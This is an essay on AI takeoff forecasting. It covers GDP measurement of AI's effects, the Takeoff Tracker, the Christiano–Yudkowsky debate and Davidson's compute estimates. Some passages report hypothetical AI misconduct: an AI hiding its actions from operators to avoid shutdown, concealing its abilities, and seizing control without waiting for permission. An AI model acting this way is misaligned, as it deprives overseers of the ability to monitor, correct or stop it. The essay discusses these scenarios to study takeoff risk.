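In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) expects at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. The model isn't enough to settle which forecast is right. Jones and Tonetti identified past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement".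 Past automation may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks.

Steady American growth is also weaker evidence than it seems that new technologies had little impact. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived without raising the long-run growth rate. Jones points out that growth might have slowed without them, in which case each made a large difference that isn't visible in the growth trend.

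*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely AI's effect on GDP could vary even over a few years. The model sets σ at 0.5 and lets displaced workers look for other jobs, though not all of them find one quickly. Depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the 32% scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP is growing 15% a year. The paper, which comes from Anthropic's research institute, attaches no probabilities to the three scenarios and leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

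### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits would not appear in GDP even if they were large. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so a free service adds little beyond any advertising it carries. If someone stops paying an accountant $200 a year and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200 until the accountant finds other work, even though the customer is better off. Korinek and colleagues leave household use of AI out of their model and note that GDP largely excludes it.

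Paid services can also be worth much more than their price. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. GDP misses much of this kind of gain because it doesn't count the difference between what people pay and the most they would have paid.

Improvements in quality are even harder to measure. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it becomes twice as useful, real GDP rises only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price. They make such adjustments for computers, where they can compare speed and memory, but there is no agreed measure of how much better a piece of advice is. GDP also leaves out most of the value of longer lives. When American deaths from syphilis fell, GDP counted only what the survivors went on to produce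 and what the country spent on treating them.

GDP can also make a technology look more useful than it has proved so far. A data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if no one ever finds a good use for it.

### AI in the American economy in 2026

So far, AI has raised American GDP mainly by adding to spending, both through this investment and through a boom in share prices. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual investment with its earlier trend. Investment was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of this was imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output. The boom in AI companies' share prices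 also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

A much larger figure from the year before is Furman's calculation, reported by Fortune (2025), that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. That calculation divides up the growth that happened and does not estimate what growth would have been without the boom. Furman said at the time that lower interest rates and electricity prices might then have made up for about half of the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 after subtracting imported hardware.

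Furman's new estimates cover only demand and leave out any gain from people using AI to work better, which is hard to find in the data. He told Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, that American output per hour had grown an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total, or less than a tenth of a point a year. He thinks perhaps one firm in ten has worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have barely started, and some are less productive while they learn, as in the productivity J-curve. He expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

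Other analyses find even less effect from AI. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity grew only 0.07% after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. One year of productivity data is very noisy, so the 0.07% doesn't rule out a modest contribution from AI.

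### The Takeoff Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve economic series that should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. Three of its themes are faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to the owners of capital, and a larger share of capital consisting of information technology. These come from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded that such growth was not near. The lab added other themes, including interest rates, which should rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and will demand more interest before they lend.

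In June 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

| Evidence for takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity and in energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along the whole supply chain |

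The last two measures are the most unusual, and neither was rising. If all the money spent on electronics went to the owners of machines and none to workers, machines would be making more machines without human labour.

The two "strong" results are less impressive than the label suggests. For each series, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values that would be normal around the series' 2010 level. A result above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence and one above 95% as strong. A series that had been climbing slowly since long before ChatGPT can therefore score as strong by continuing to climb, and the lab says both series have done this. It chose this rule because it thinks a persistent trend is itself evidence. The tracker also leaves out productivity gains that official accounts miss. Nordhaus had wanted to include these gains, and the lab plans to add them.

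### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Most of the tracker's indicators would rise only after AI had changed a good part of the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that this could be too late. He was responding partly to Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Kokotajlo cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks it could easily come years before growth in world output speeds up, although it could also come after.

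Kokotajlo's main argument is that taking power and speeding up the world economy need different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI would have to be cheaper than the people it replaces. An AI system or the people controlling it might take power just by winning over a government or neutralising a small group of opponents. He imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which would be far too expensive to replace office workers but could still be worth paying for as a political strategist. A government might also keep its best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

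The arithmetic of GDP makes this more plausible. In the basket example, output is nearly the same whether half of all goods become 10 or 10,000 times cheaper, though an AI that could cause the larger drop would probably be far more powerful. Damage doesn't have the same limit. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of an input with a 2% share raises output by 2% if nothing else changes, but losing 90% of that input lowers output by 15%.

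Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example of a change in who held power that someone watching only world output would have missed. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet gross world product still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and in his reading world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

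Christiano replied that growth was already unusual well before 1700, especially in Europe. Before industrialisation, output grew roughly in line with population, so he compared population growth rates.

| Period | World | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% a year | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

Kokotajlo answered with estimates of GWP growth, which were 0.27% a year around 1500 and 1600, 0.12% around 1650 and 0.40% around 1700. The only higher estimate in the previous two thousand years was 0.47% around 1350, which he attributed to recovery from disasters. He said that, based on these estimates, an observer could first have noticed a new kind of growth in 1700, and that the conquests were well under way by then.

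Christiano objected that even 0.14% a year was fast if it lasted. At that rate, a population doubles in 500 years, and the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, whereas rough estimates put the real increase nearer 50-fold. Recovery from disasters couldn't explain growth between 1000 and 1500, because the disasters also fell within that period. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than GWP. He still considered it plausible that AI could pass the point of no return before growth accelerated.

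Christiano seems right that a careful observer could have seen something happening before 1700. But the figures for Spain fit his view poorly. Spain conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, yet its population growth rose only from 0.11 to 0.13% a year, so even an observer with accurate national figures would have seen little sign of a new empire.

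## Does the pursuit of profit make value smoother than technology?

GDP changes smoothly partly because it adds up thousands of industries. The pursuit of profit may also smooth the value of even a single product. If people know that reaching some level of performance will pay well, they will spend more to reach it, and the spending will use up much of the gain.

### The island and the gun

If islanders' boats gain a little range every year, their trade can still grow suddenly. When the next island is 50 miles away, a boat that can travel 49 miles is useless for trading with it, but a boat with slightly more range opens up all of its trade. AI Impacts calls this a *payoff threshold* and considers whether AI could have one, so that steady technical progress would bring a sudden rise in AI's economic value or its ability to take over the world.

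AI Impacts thinks there is a stronger theoretical reason to expect the opposite, that value rises more smoothly than technical performance. In its imaginary example, existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second. Faster bullets are only slightly more useful, except that passing 500 metres a second makes a gun 100 times as useful. Buyers would pay 100 times as much for that gun, so it is worth making even if production costs nearly 100 times as much. The speed record would then jump, but neither the maker nor the buyer would gain much, because the better gun would also be far more expensive.

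In the table's example, an ordinary gun is worth $100 to its buyer and costs $90 to make, and the cost of making a 500-metre gun falls by 10% a year. Competing makers switch to the 500-metre gun as soon as that cost drops to $9,990.

| | Speed (metres a second) | Worth to the buyer | Cost to make | Worth minus cost | Worth per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gun | 100 | $100 | $90 | $10 | 1.11 |
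| Fast gun, when makers switch | 500 | $10,000 | $9,990 | $10 | 1.00 |
| One year later | 500 | $10,000 | $8,991 | $1,009 | 1.11 |
| Ten years later | 500 | $10,000 | $3,483 | $6,517 | 2.87 |

As AI Impacts argues, the net value of a gun doesn't change at the switch, even though speed rises fivefold. But a year later the net value is 100 times as high. The spending turns a jump in value into a change in its growth rate, and most people would struggle to tell the two apart. If the cost fell by only 1% a year, net value would take about ten years to rise 100-fold.

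The last column looks much smoother because it shows worth divided by cost, not the difference between them. So whether value jumps depends on the choice of axis, as it does for technical metrics.

### When spending doesn't smooth value

The argument requires the makers to know about the threshold. If they don't, they might raise bullet speed by 10 metres a second each year for its slight benefits. After 40 years they reach 500 metres a second, exactly on trend, and guns suddenly become 100 times as useful at almost no extra cost. Value then jumps while the technology improves steadily, which is the reverse of AI Impacts' conclusion.

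Thresholds can be hard to foresee. Grace notes that people seem to have realized nuclear weapons were possible only after a huge effort to develop them was already well worth trying. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* but which later became the basis of modern AI.

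The pursuit of profit also makes value smoother only if spending more money brings progress sooner. Before the First World War, the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered a large cash prize for flying across the Atlantic. Nobody won it until 1919, after the war had produced much better aircraft. If a project has to wait for advances elsewhere, it may become possible at an ordinary cost, and most of the gain then arrives at once.

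Competition matters because it makes firms start early. Suppose a technology would earn $50 million a year forever, which makes it worth $1 billion at an interest rate of 5%, and the cost of developing it falls by 20% a year. If the first firm to develop it gets the whole market, rivals will race to start as soon as the cost falls to $1 billion, and the winner gains almost nothing. A firm without rivals gains more by waiting about seven more years, until the cost is $200 million, because each year of delay before then saves more than the earnings it gives up. When the firm does develop the technology, it gains $800 million at once.

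Spending can offset only the spender's own gains. Suppose an AI system is worth $1 billion to a company and costs $990 million to build, but does $5 billion of damage to other people. The company gains only $10 million, while the harm to others is sudden and large. Likewise, a new weapon's high price does not reduce the losses of a city it is used against.

The gun example also doesn't separate the cost of developing a product from the cost of making each copy. For software, nearly all of the cost is development. A company might spend $900 million over three years on a program that saves its users $500 million a year. Even if the company makes almost no profit, the users' savings begin on the day of release, and the earlier spending doesn't make them more gradual.

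AI Impacts points out that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse. This does little to answer the threshold argument, which is about cases where a slightly worse version is far less useful.

### Which metrics jumped

AI Impacts calls its reply theoretical and says it doesn't know how well supported the reply is. The atomic bomb provides some support, since explosive energy per kilogram jumped but energy per dollar did not clearly jump. Broader evidence comes from the group's 38 historical trends, which Grace sorted by type.

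| Type of trend | Number of trends | Jumps of ten years or more per trend | Jumps of a hundred years or more per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's firing rate | 16 | 4.6 | 2 |
| All others | 22 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Grace also separated features, which are good but not the main point of an activity, from measures of overall performance, and found that features jumped more often. This would be expected if people sacrifice other qualities, including low cost, to improve one feature. Only three metrics measured value net of cost. None of them jumped, but their data was especially hard to collect, so Grace thinks the researchers were more likely to have missed jumps in them.

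At least 37 of the 88 jumps that AI Impacts counts come from six trends, four in the height of structures and two in the size of warships. The height trends overlap, so one Egyptian pyramid can count several times. Fitting a hyperbola to warship size instead of a straight line or an exponential removes the 17 or more jumps there. If all six trends count as product features, the other ten product features still averaged roughly 2.5 to 3.7 jumps each. The difference between the two groups therefore seems real, but smaller than it first appears.

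The selection of trends could also have produced some of the difference. AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. People may find it easier to spot a jump in the size of a ship than in the value of shipping, in which case the list would contain too many features that jump. Grace adds that product features may be easier to measure.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a jump. Sempere compiled a separate list of technologies that was meant to be closer to a random sample. A reply to his *a prior for technological discontinuities* compares the eight cases that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had marked seven as plausibly big jumps and one as a possible medium-sized jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

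Even if features jump more often, the pursuit of profit may not be the reason. Overall performance usually depends on many parts, so a jump in one part may hardly show in the total. Grace raises this possibility but notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics, which should depend on few parts, were not especially jumpy. She also leaves open the most important question here, whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them. A good test would compare similar metrics that attracted very different amounts of effort.

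### Humans and chimpanzees

A metric can jump easily if nobody was trying to improve it before. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of a sudden rise in the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, because a rich person has taken an interest in them. Paul Christiano thinks something similar explains the apparent jump in intelligence from chimpanzees to humans.

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains have much the same structure, yet only humans have science, cities and spacecraft. Some people conclude that AI could also go from modest to enormous ability after a small change in design.

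Christiano replies, in a passage Ngo quotes, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on culture. So simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could have gone unused for a long time. In his view, traits under selection change gradually, but other traits can change extremely fast. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

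Evolution also fails to meet two of the conditions that the gun makers met. It can't select skills for the benefit they will bring to an animal's distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even if the group gains a great deal.

AI Impacts argues that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at that than earlier human-like species were. It adds that much of human success may come more from language, which lets groups share discoveries, than from greater individual intelligence.

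In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that evolution was not trying to produce scientists, and that general ability should develop at least somewhat differently when people aim for it. But he thought the human case still showed something about which designs are possible. Evolution selected early humans for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and relatively few genetic changes gave them brains that could also design nuclear power plants. He concluded that some possible minds must be able to do far more kinds of things after a small addition to their design. He objected that Christiano only showed why AI might be different, and then treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

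These positions are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky's argument is about which designs exist and Christiano's is mostly about when people looking for useful designs will find them. According to a reply to Ngo's essay, small changes could obviously make chimpanzees far better at building up culture, since humans evolved somehow. The open question is whether AI developers would miss similar changes.

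Ngo doubts that developers will always find simple, powerful changes to AI in time. He suspects that nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture before seeing an example of it. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. Christiano's argument depends on both claims. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. However, Ngo calls such estimates very rough, and progress could be smooth for other reasons.

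Some evidence that would help comes from animals. Ngo considers three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced culture and how likely each is to be the main one.

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture would be useful to them, but evolution doesn't directly select for it | 45% | Chimpanzees already help one another, so evolution can overcome some obstacles to cooperation |
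| Culture isn't very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Culture becomes much more useful as copying gets more accurate |
| Cultural skills are too complex for them to evolve | 15% | Human infants' ability to learn language seems very sophisticated |

The explanation at the top fits Christiano's view best, though the evidence beside it counts somewhat against that explanation. If evolution could produce helpful behaviour in chimpanzees, it is harder to explain why it didn't also produce simple culture. A long breeding experiment could support Christiano, since Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

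The other two explanations suggest that abilities could rise abruptly even under steady selection. For example, suppose each person who learns a skill has a 90% chance of correctly passing it on to one other person. The skill then reaches an average of 10 people before it is lost, compared with 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying could therefore have made culture far more valuable, which would be a payoff threshold in nature.

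*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, argues that the human jump had a cause specific to evolution. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change passes to the next generation. Humans escaped this limit by teaching one another. AI developers don't face this limit, because they can copy a trained system and already train it on what people have written. If Pope is right, AI has already had much of the benefit that culture gave humans.

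The most informative evidence from AI would concern abilities that many well-funded developers are trying hard to improve. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a small design change suddenly improved such an ability and the gain carried over to many unrelated tasks. Christiano's view would gain support if those abilities kept improving steadily and jumps occurred mainly in abilities nobody was working on. So far, coding agents fit Christiano's view better, because they became useful and profitable while still needing people to review their work.

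However, it may be hard to say which abilities developers are working on. They want AI to be useful in general, but Ngo points out that they may end up training it on the tasks that are easiest to measure and hoping the skills carry over. Abilities that are hard to measure could then jump for the same reason that human culture did, even though developers had wanted them all along.

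## What do the sides in the AI takeoff debate expect to be continuous?

Each side in the debate over AI takeoff expects something to change smoothly. Paul Christiano expects AI's usefulness, and therefore the economy, to grow smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that the underlying technology may improve smoothly, and expects world output to stay on its usual trend until a sudden catastrophe. Tom Davidson's estimates suggest that smooth progress could still take AI from modest to enormous ability in under a year.

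### Christiano on usefulness

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that world output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with going straight from ordinary growth to doubling every year. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

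His main reason is that people can usually build a worse version of something first, and a worse version of a very valuable thing is still valuable. If a company could raise the money to train an AI system capable of taking over the world, another could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. The earlier company would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

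In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about the essay, Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI that improves AI. Suppose human researchers double AI's abilities every year. An AI system that would need ten years to do this alone adds about a tenth to their speed. One that would need a year adds as much as all the researchers do, so together they take about six months. A system that could do it in ten seconds would come much later, when AI was already doing nearly all the research. So when AI overtakes human researchers, doubling its abilities still takes months rather than seconds.

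However, he thought a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

### Yudkowsky on technology and its effects

Yudkowsky agreed that one can always find some quantity that changed continuously before a breakthrough, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the impact. One of his examples was an AI system that hides what it does from its operators. If it can hide only 95% of its actions, it has an incentive to behave well, because the operators could notice the rest and shut it down. If it can hide everything, that incentive disappears, so a small gain in its ability to hide could completely change its behaviour.

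Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. An increase from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but an increase from 66 to 200 completely changes society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

Yudkowsky expects GDP to show little of this in advance, because regulators, companies and voters block most of what AI could do for the economy. He suggested that the developer of a world-ending AI might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end some years before the developer could get permission to sell it. In his main scenario, GDP growth stays at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone in a matter of seconds.

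An AI system trying to avoid alarming people might also hide its abilities, which would further limit its economic effects. People who hold this view therefore don't find smooth economic growth reassuring.

If Anyone Builds It, the later companion to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, describes a fast takeoff as fairly likely but unnecessary to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, though the speed of improvement affects how much warning they get.

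### Continuous progress can be very fast

Davidson measures capabilities takeoff by the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The definition doesn't require anyone to use the AI.

His model estimates how much more *effective compute* the higher level needs. This is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he also considered a much smaller gap of about 10 times, based partly on the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. He thought effective compute would probably grow at least fivefold a year during this period and might grow a hundredfold. The time needed is

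years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Gap in effective compute | At 5 times a year | At 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |

None of these cases contains a jump. Davidson gave a 25% chance that the whole period would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three. He made these estimates in 2023 and described them as far from robust.

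Christiano's own numbers allow something similar. He suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If that pattern continued forever, the total would be

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Physical limits would stop it well before then, but the sequence has no sudden step anywhere.

Davidson expected impact takeoff to be slower if AI reliably does what people want, with around ten years between using it for 20% of economic tasks and using it for more than 95%. If it doesn't, he expected impact to be faster than capabilities, because AI systems could stop waiting for permission once they were able to take control. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be capable of this before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

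### Why smooth GDP doesn't settle the debate

Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth before a catastrophe, and Christiano expects it before AI becomes a large part of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates Christiano's view by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the size of the rest, and the rest grows by 3% a year. The table shows how fast total output grows at two growth rates for the AI part.

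| Year | AI part triples every year | AI part grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 80% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 432% |
| 5 | 16% | |
| 6 | 37% | |
| 7 | 78% | |
| 8 | 129% | |

Christiano predicts that total output will complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Whether he is right depends on how fast AI grows as well as on whether it grows smoothly. If AI grows at a constant rate and triples every year, his prediction comes true by a margin of about two months. If it grows tenfold every year, the prediction fails. In either case, little would be visible in the first year of GDP figures.

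Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier test. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would count in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it. But they found no equivalent test that could favour Yudkowsky well in advance. His view is hard to test because years of ordinary growth can't refute it, though it could still be right. Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control before growth accelerates is hard to test for the same reason.

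The sides mainly disagree about whether slightly weaker AI would already be very useful, whether institutions would let people use it, and how strongly AI would speed up its own development. The evidence from 2026 bears more on these questions than on GDP.

### Have useful precursors appeared?

In 2021 the two men discussed Codex, an early OpenAI system that wrote computer code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach a level under $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, it would earn at most about $320 million a year by 2026. Anthropic's run rate alone was $81 billion in October 2026. If a tenth of that came from coding, Anthropic's coding income would be 25 times his guess.

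He was much too cautious about the speed, but Anthropic's revenue grew in stages, which supports his view that useful and profitable systems come before overwhelming ones. This growth is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as Codex. Yudkowsky also thought AI companions could become a hundred-billion-dollar industry before anything drastic happened.

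*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how useful AI agents are on whole projects by giving them real freelance jobs and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

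If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, AI would go from completing 10% of these projects to completing 90% in about a year and a half. The estimates were 4 years for METR's tasks and 12 years for those in the MIT study. This is some evidence that complete projects become feasible quite abruptly, as one would expect if a single serious mistake can ruin them. Still, some systems succeeded 21% of the time, so AI did not go straight from useless to excellent. The result best fits Davidson's picture of fast, continuous progress. It measures what AI can do, not how many clients have replaced freelancers with it.

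Test scores have come closer to showing a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits different curves to four measures of capability and checks how well each predicts later results. For Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models fit best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

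WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training.

These results partly support Yudkowsky, because a change in method seems to have suddenly improved abilities that many well-funded developers were already working on. But his argument about general ability depends on the gain carrying over to unrelated tasks, and the evidence for that is weak. Christiano's claim is also about usefulness, which these tests don't directly measure.

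The two also disagreed about where a dangerous system would come from. Yudkowsky pointed out that inventors often succeed where few others are investing, as the Wright brothers did. He thought somebody might spend $1 billion on an unusual approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano expected companies to invest so heavily in all the relevant technologies that nobody could get far ahead this way. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

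The leading developers' revenue shows that the main approach is crowded, as Christiano expected. It is weak evidence about whether they have neglected a better one.

### The reactor and the strength of feedback

Feedback could make a small difference in technology matter enormously even if everyone is investing. In a nuclear reactor, let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Starting with one neutron,

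expected neutrons after n generations = k^n

After 10,000 generations, this is about 0.00005 if k is 0.999 and about 22,000 if k is 1.001. A 0.2% difference in k changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million. Yudkowsky used these values to answer Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He agreed about the order, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

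For AI, a generation would be a round of research in which better AI helps produce still better AI. The length of a round matters as much as k. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 rounds, which is 13 years if a round lasts a week but less than 12 hours if it lasts a minute.

A reactor below the threshold can also give some warning. If an outside source keeps adding neutrons, each one eventually leads to a total of

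1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons, including itself. That is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Human researchers would play the part of the outside source. AI that was close to sustaining its own progress should therefore already be multiplying what they achieve, which favours Christiano. But the warning is useful only if k rises slowly enough for people to react, and Yudkowsky noted that the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction had been almost ready to do so just an hour earlier.

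### Does the fall in pretraining loss show feedback?

The most striking acceleration of 2026 is in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures, measured on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

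Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years, and at the new rate about one. This is a change in growth rate, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

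Catching up could produce the same pattern. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The figures give this explanation some support. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released at most about a year apart. At that rate, it would have reached 0.76 by early 2025. The 2026 result therefore came later than this trend predicts, even though it is far ahead of the other trend, but a trend based on two models is weak evidence.

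The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

Loss is a poor guide to usefulness. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while AI improved greatly. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that even among open-weight reasoning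 models with the same loss, capability rises about half as fast as it does for the best such models.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem.

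The loss figures support Yudkowsky's point that a technical curve can be a poor guide to effects. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from 40% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted from those numbers that the better model would produce groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky said in November that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. But the figures don't show that small improvements in loss cause large jumps in ability, because reinforcement learning was improving too.

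### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Data on research work are closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

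If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85 times as fast

The equivalent figure for March is 1.3. Christiano's milestone is AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, so this simple calculation puts OpenAI close to it. The real speed-up is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, failed attempts take up their time, and some experiments have to wait for computing power. *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI report from the previous September, says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

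Individual researchers may gain more from AI than their field does. METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Merged code is only one input to better AI, as it was only one input to finished software in the study of GitHub developers.

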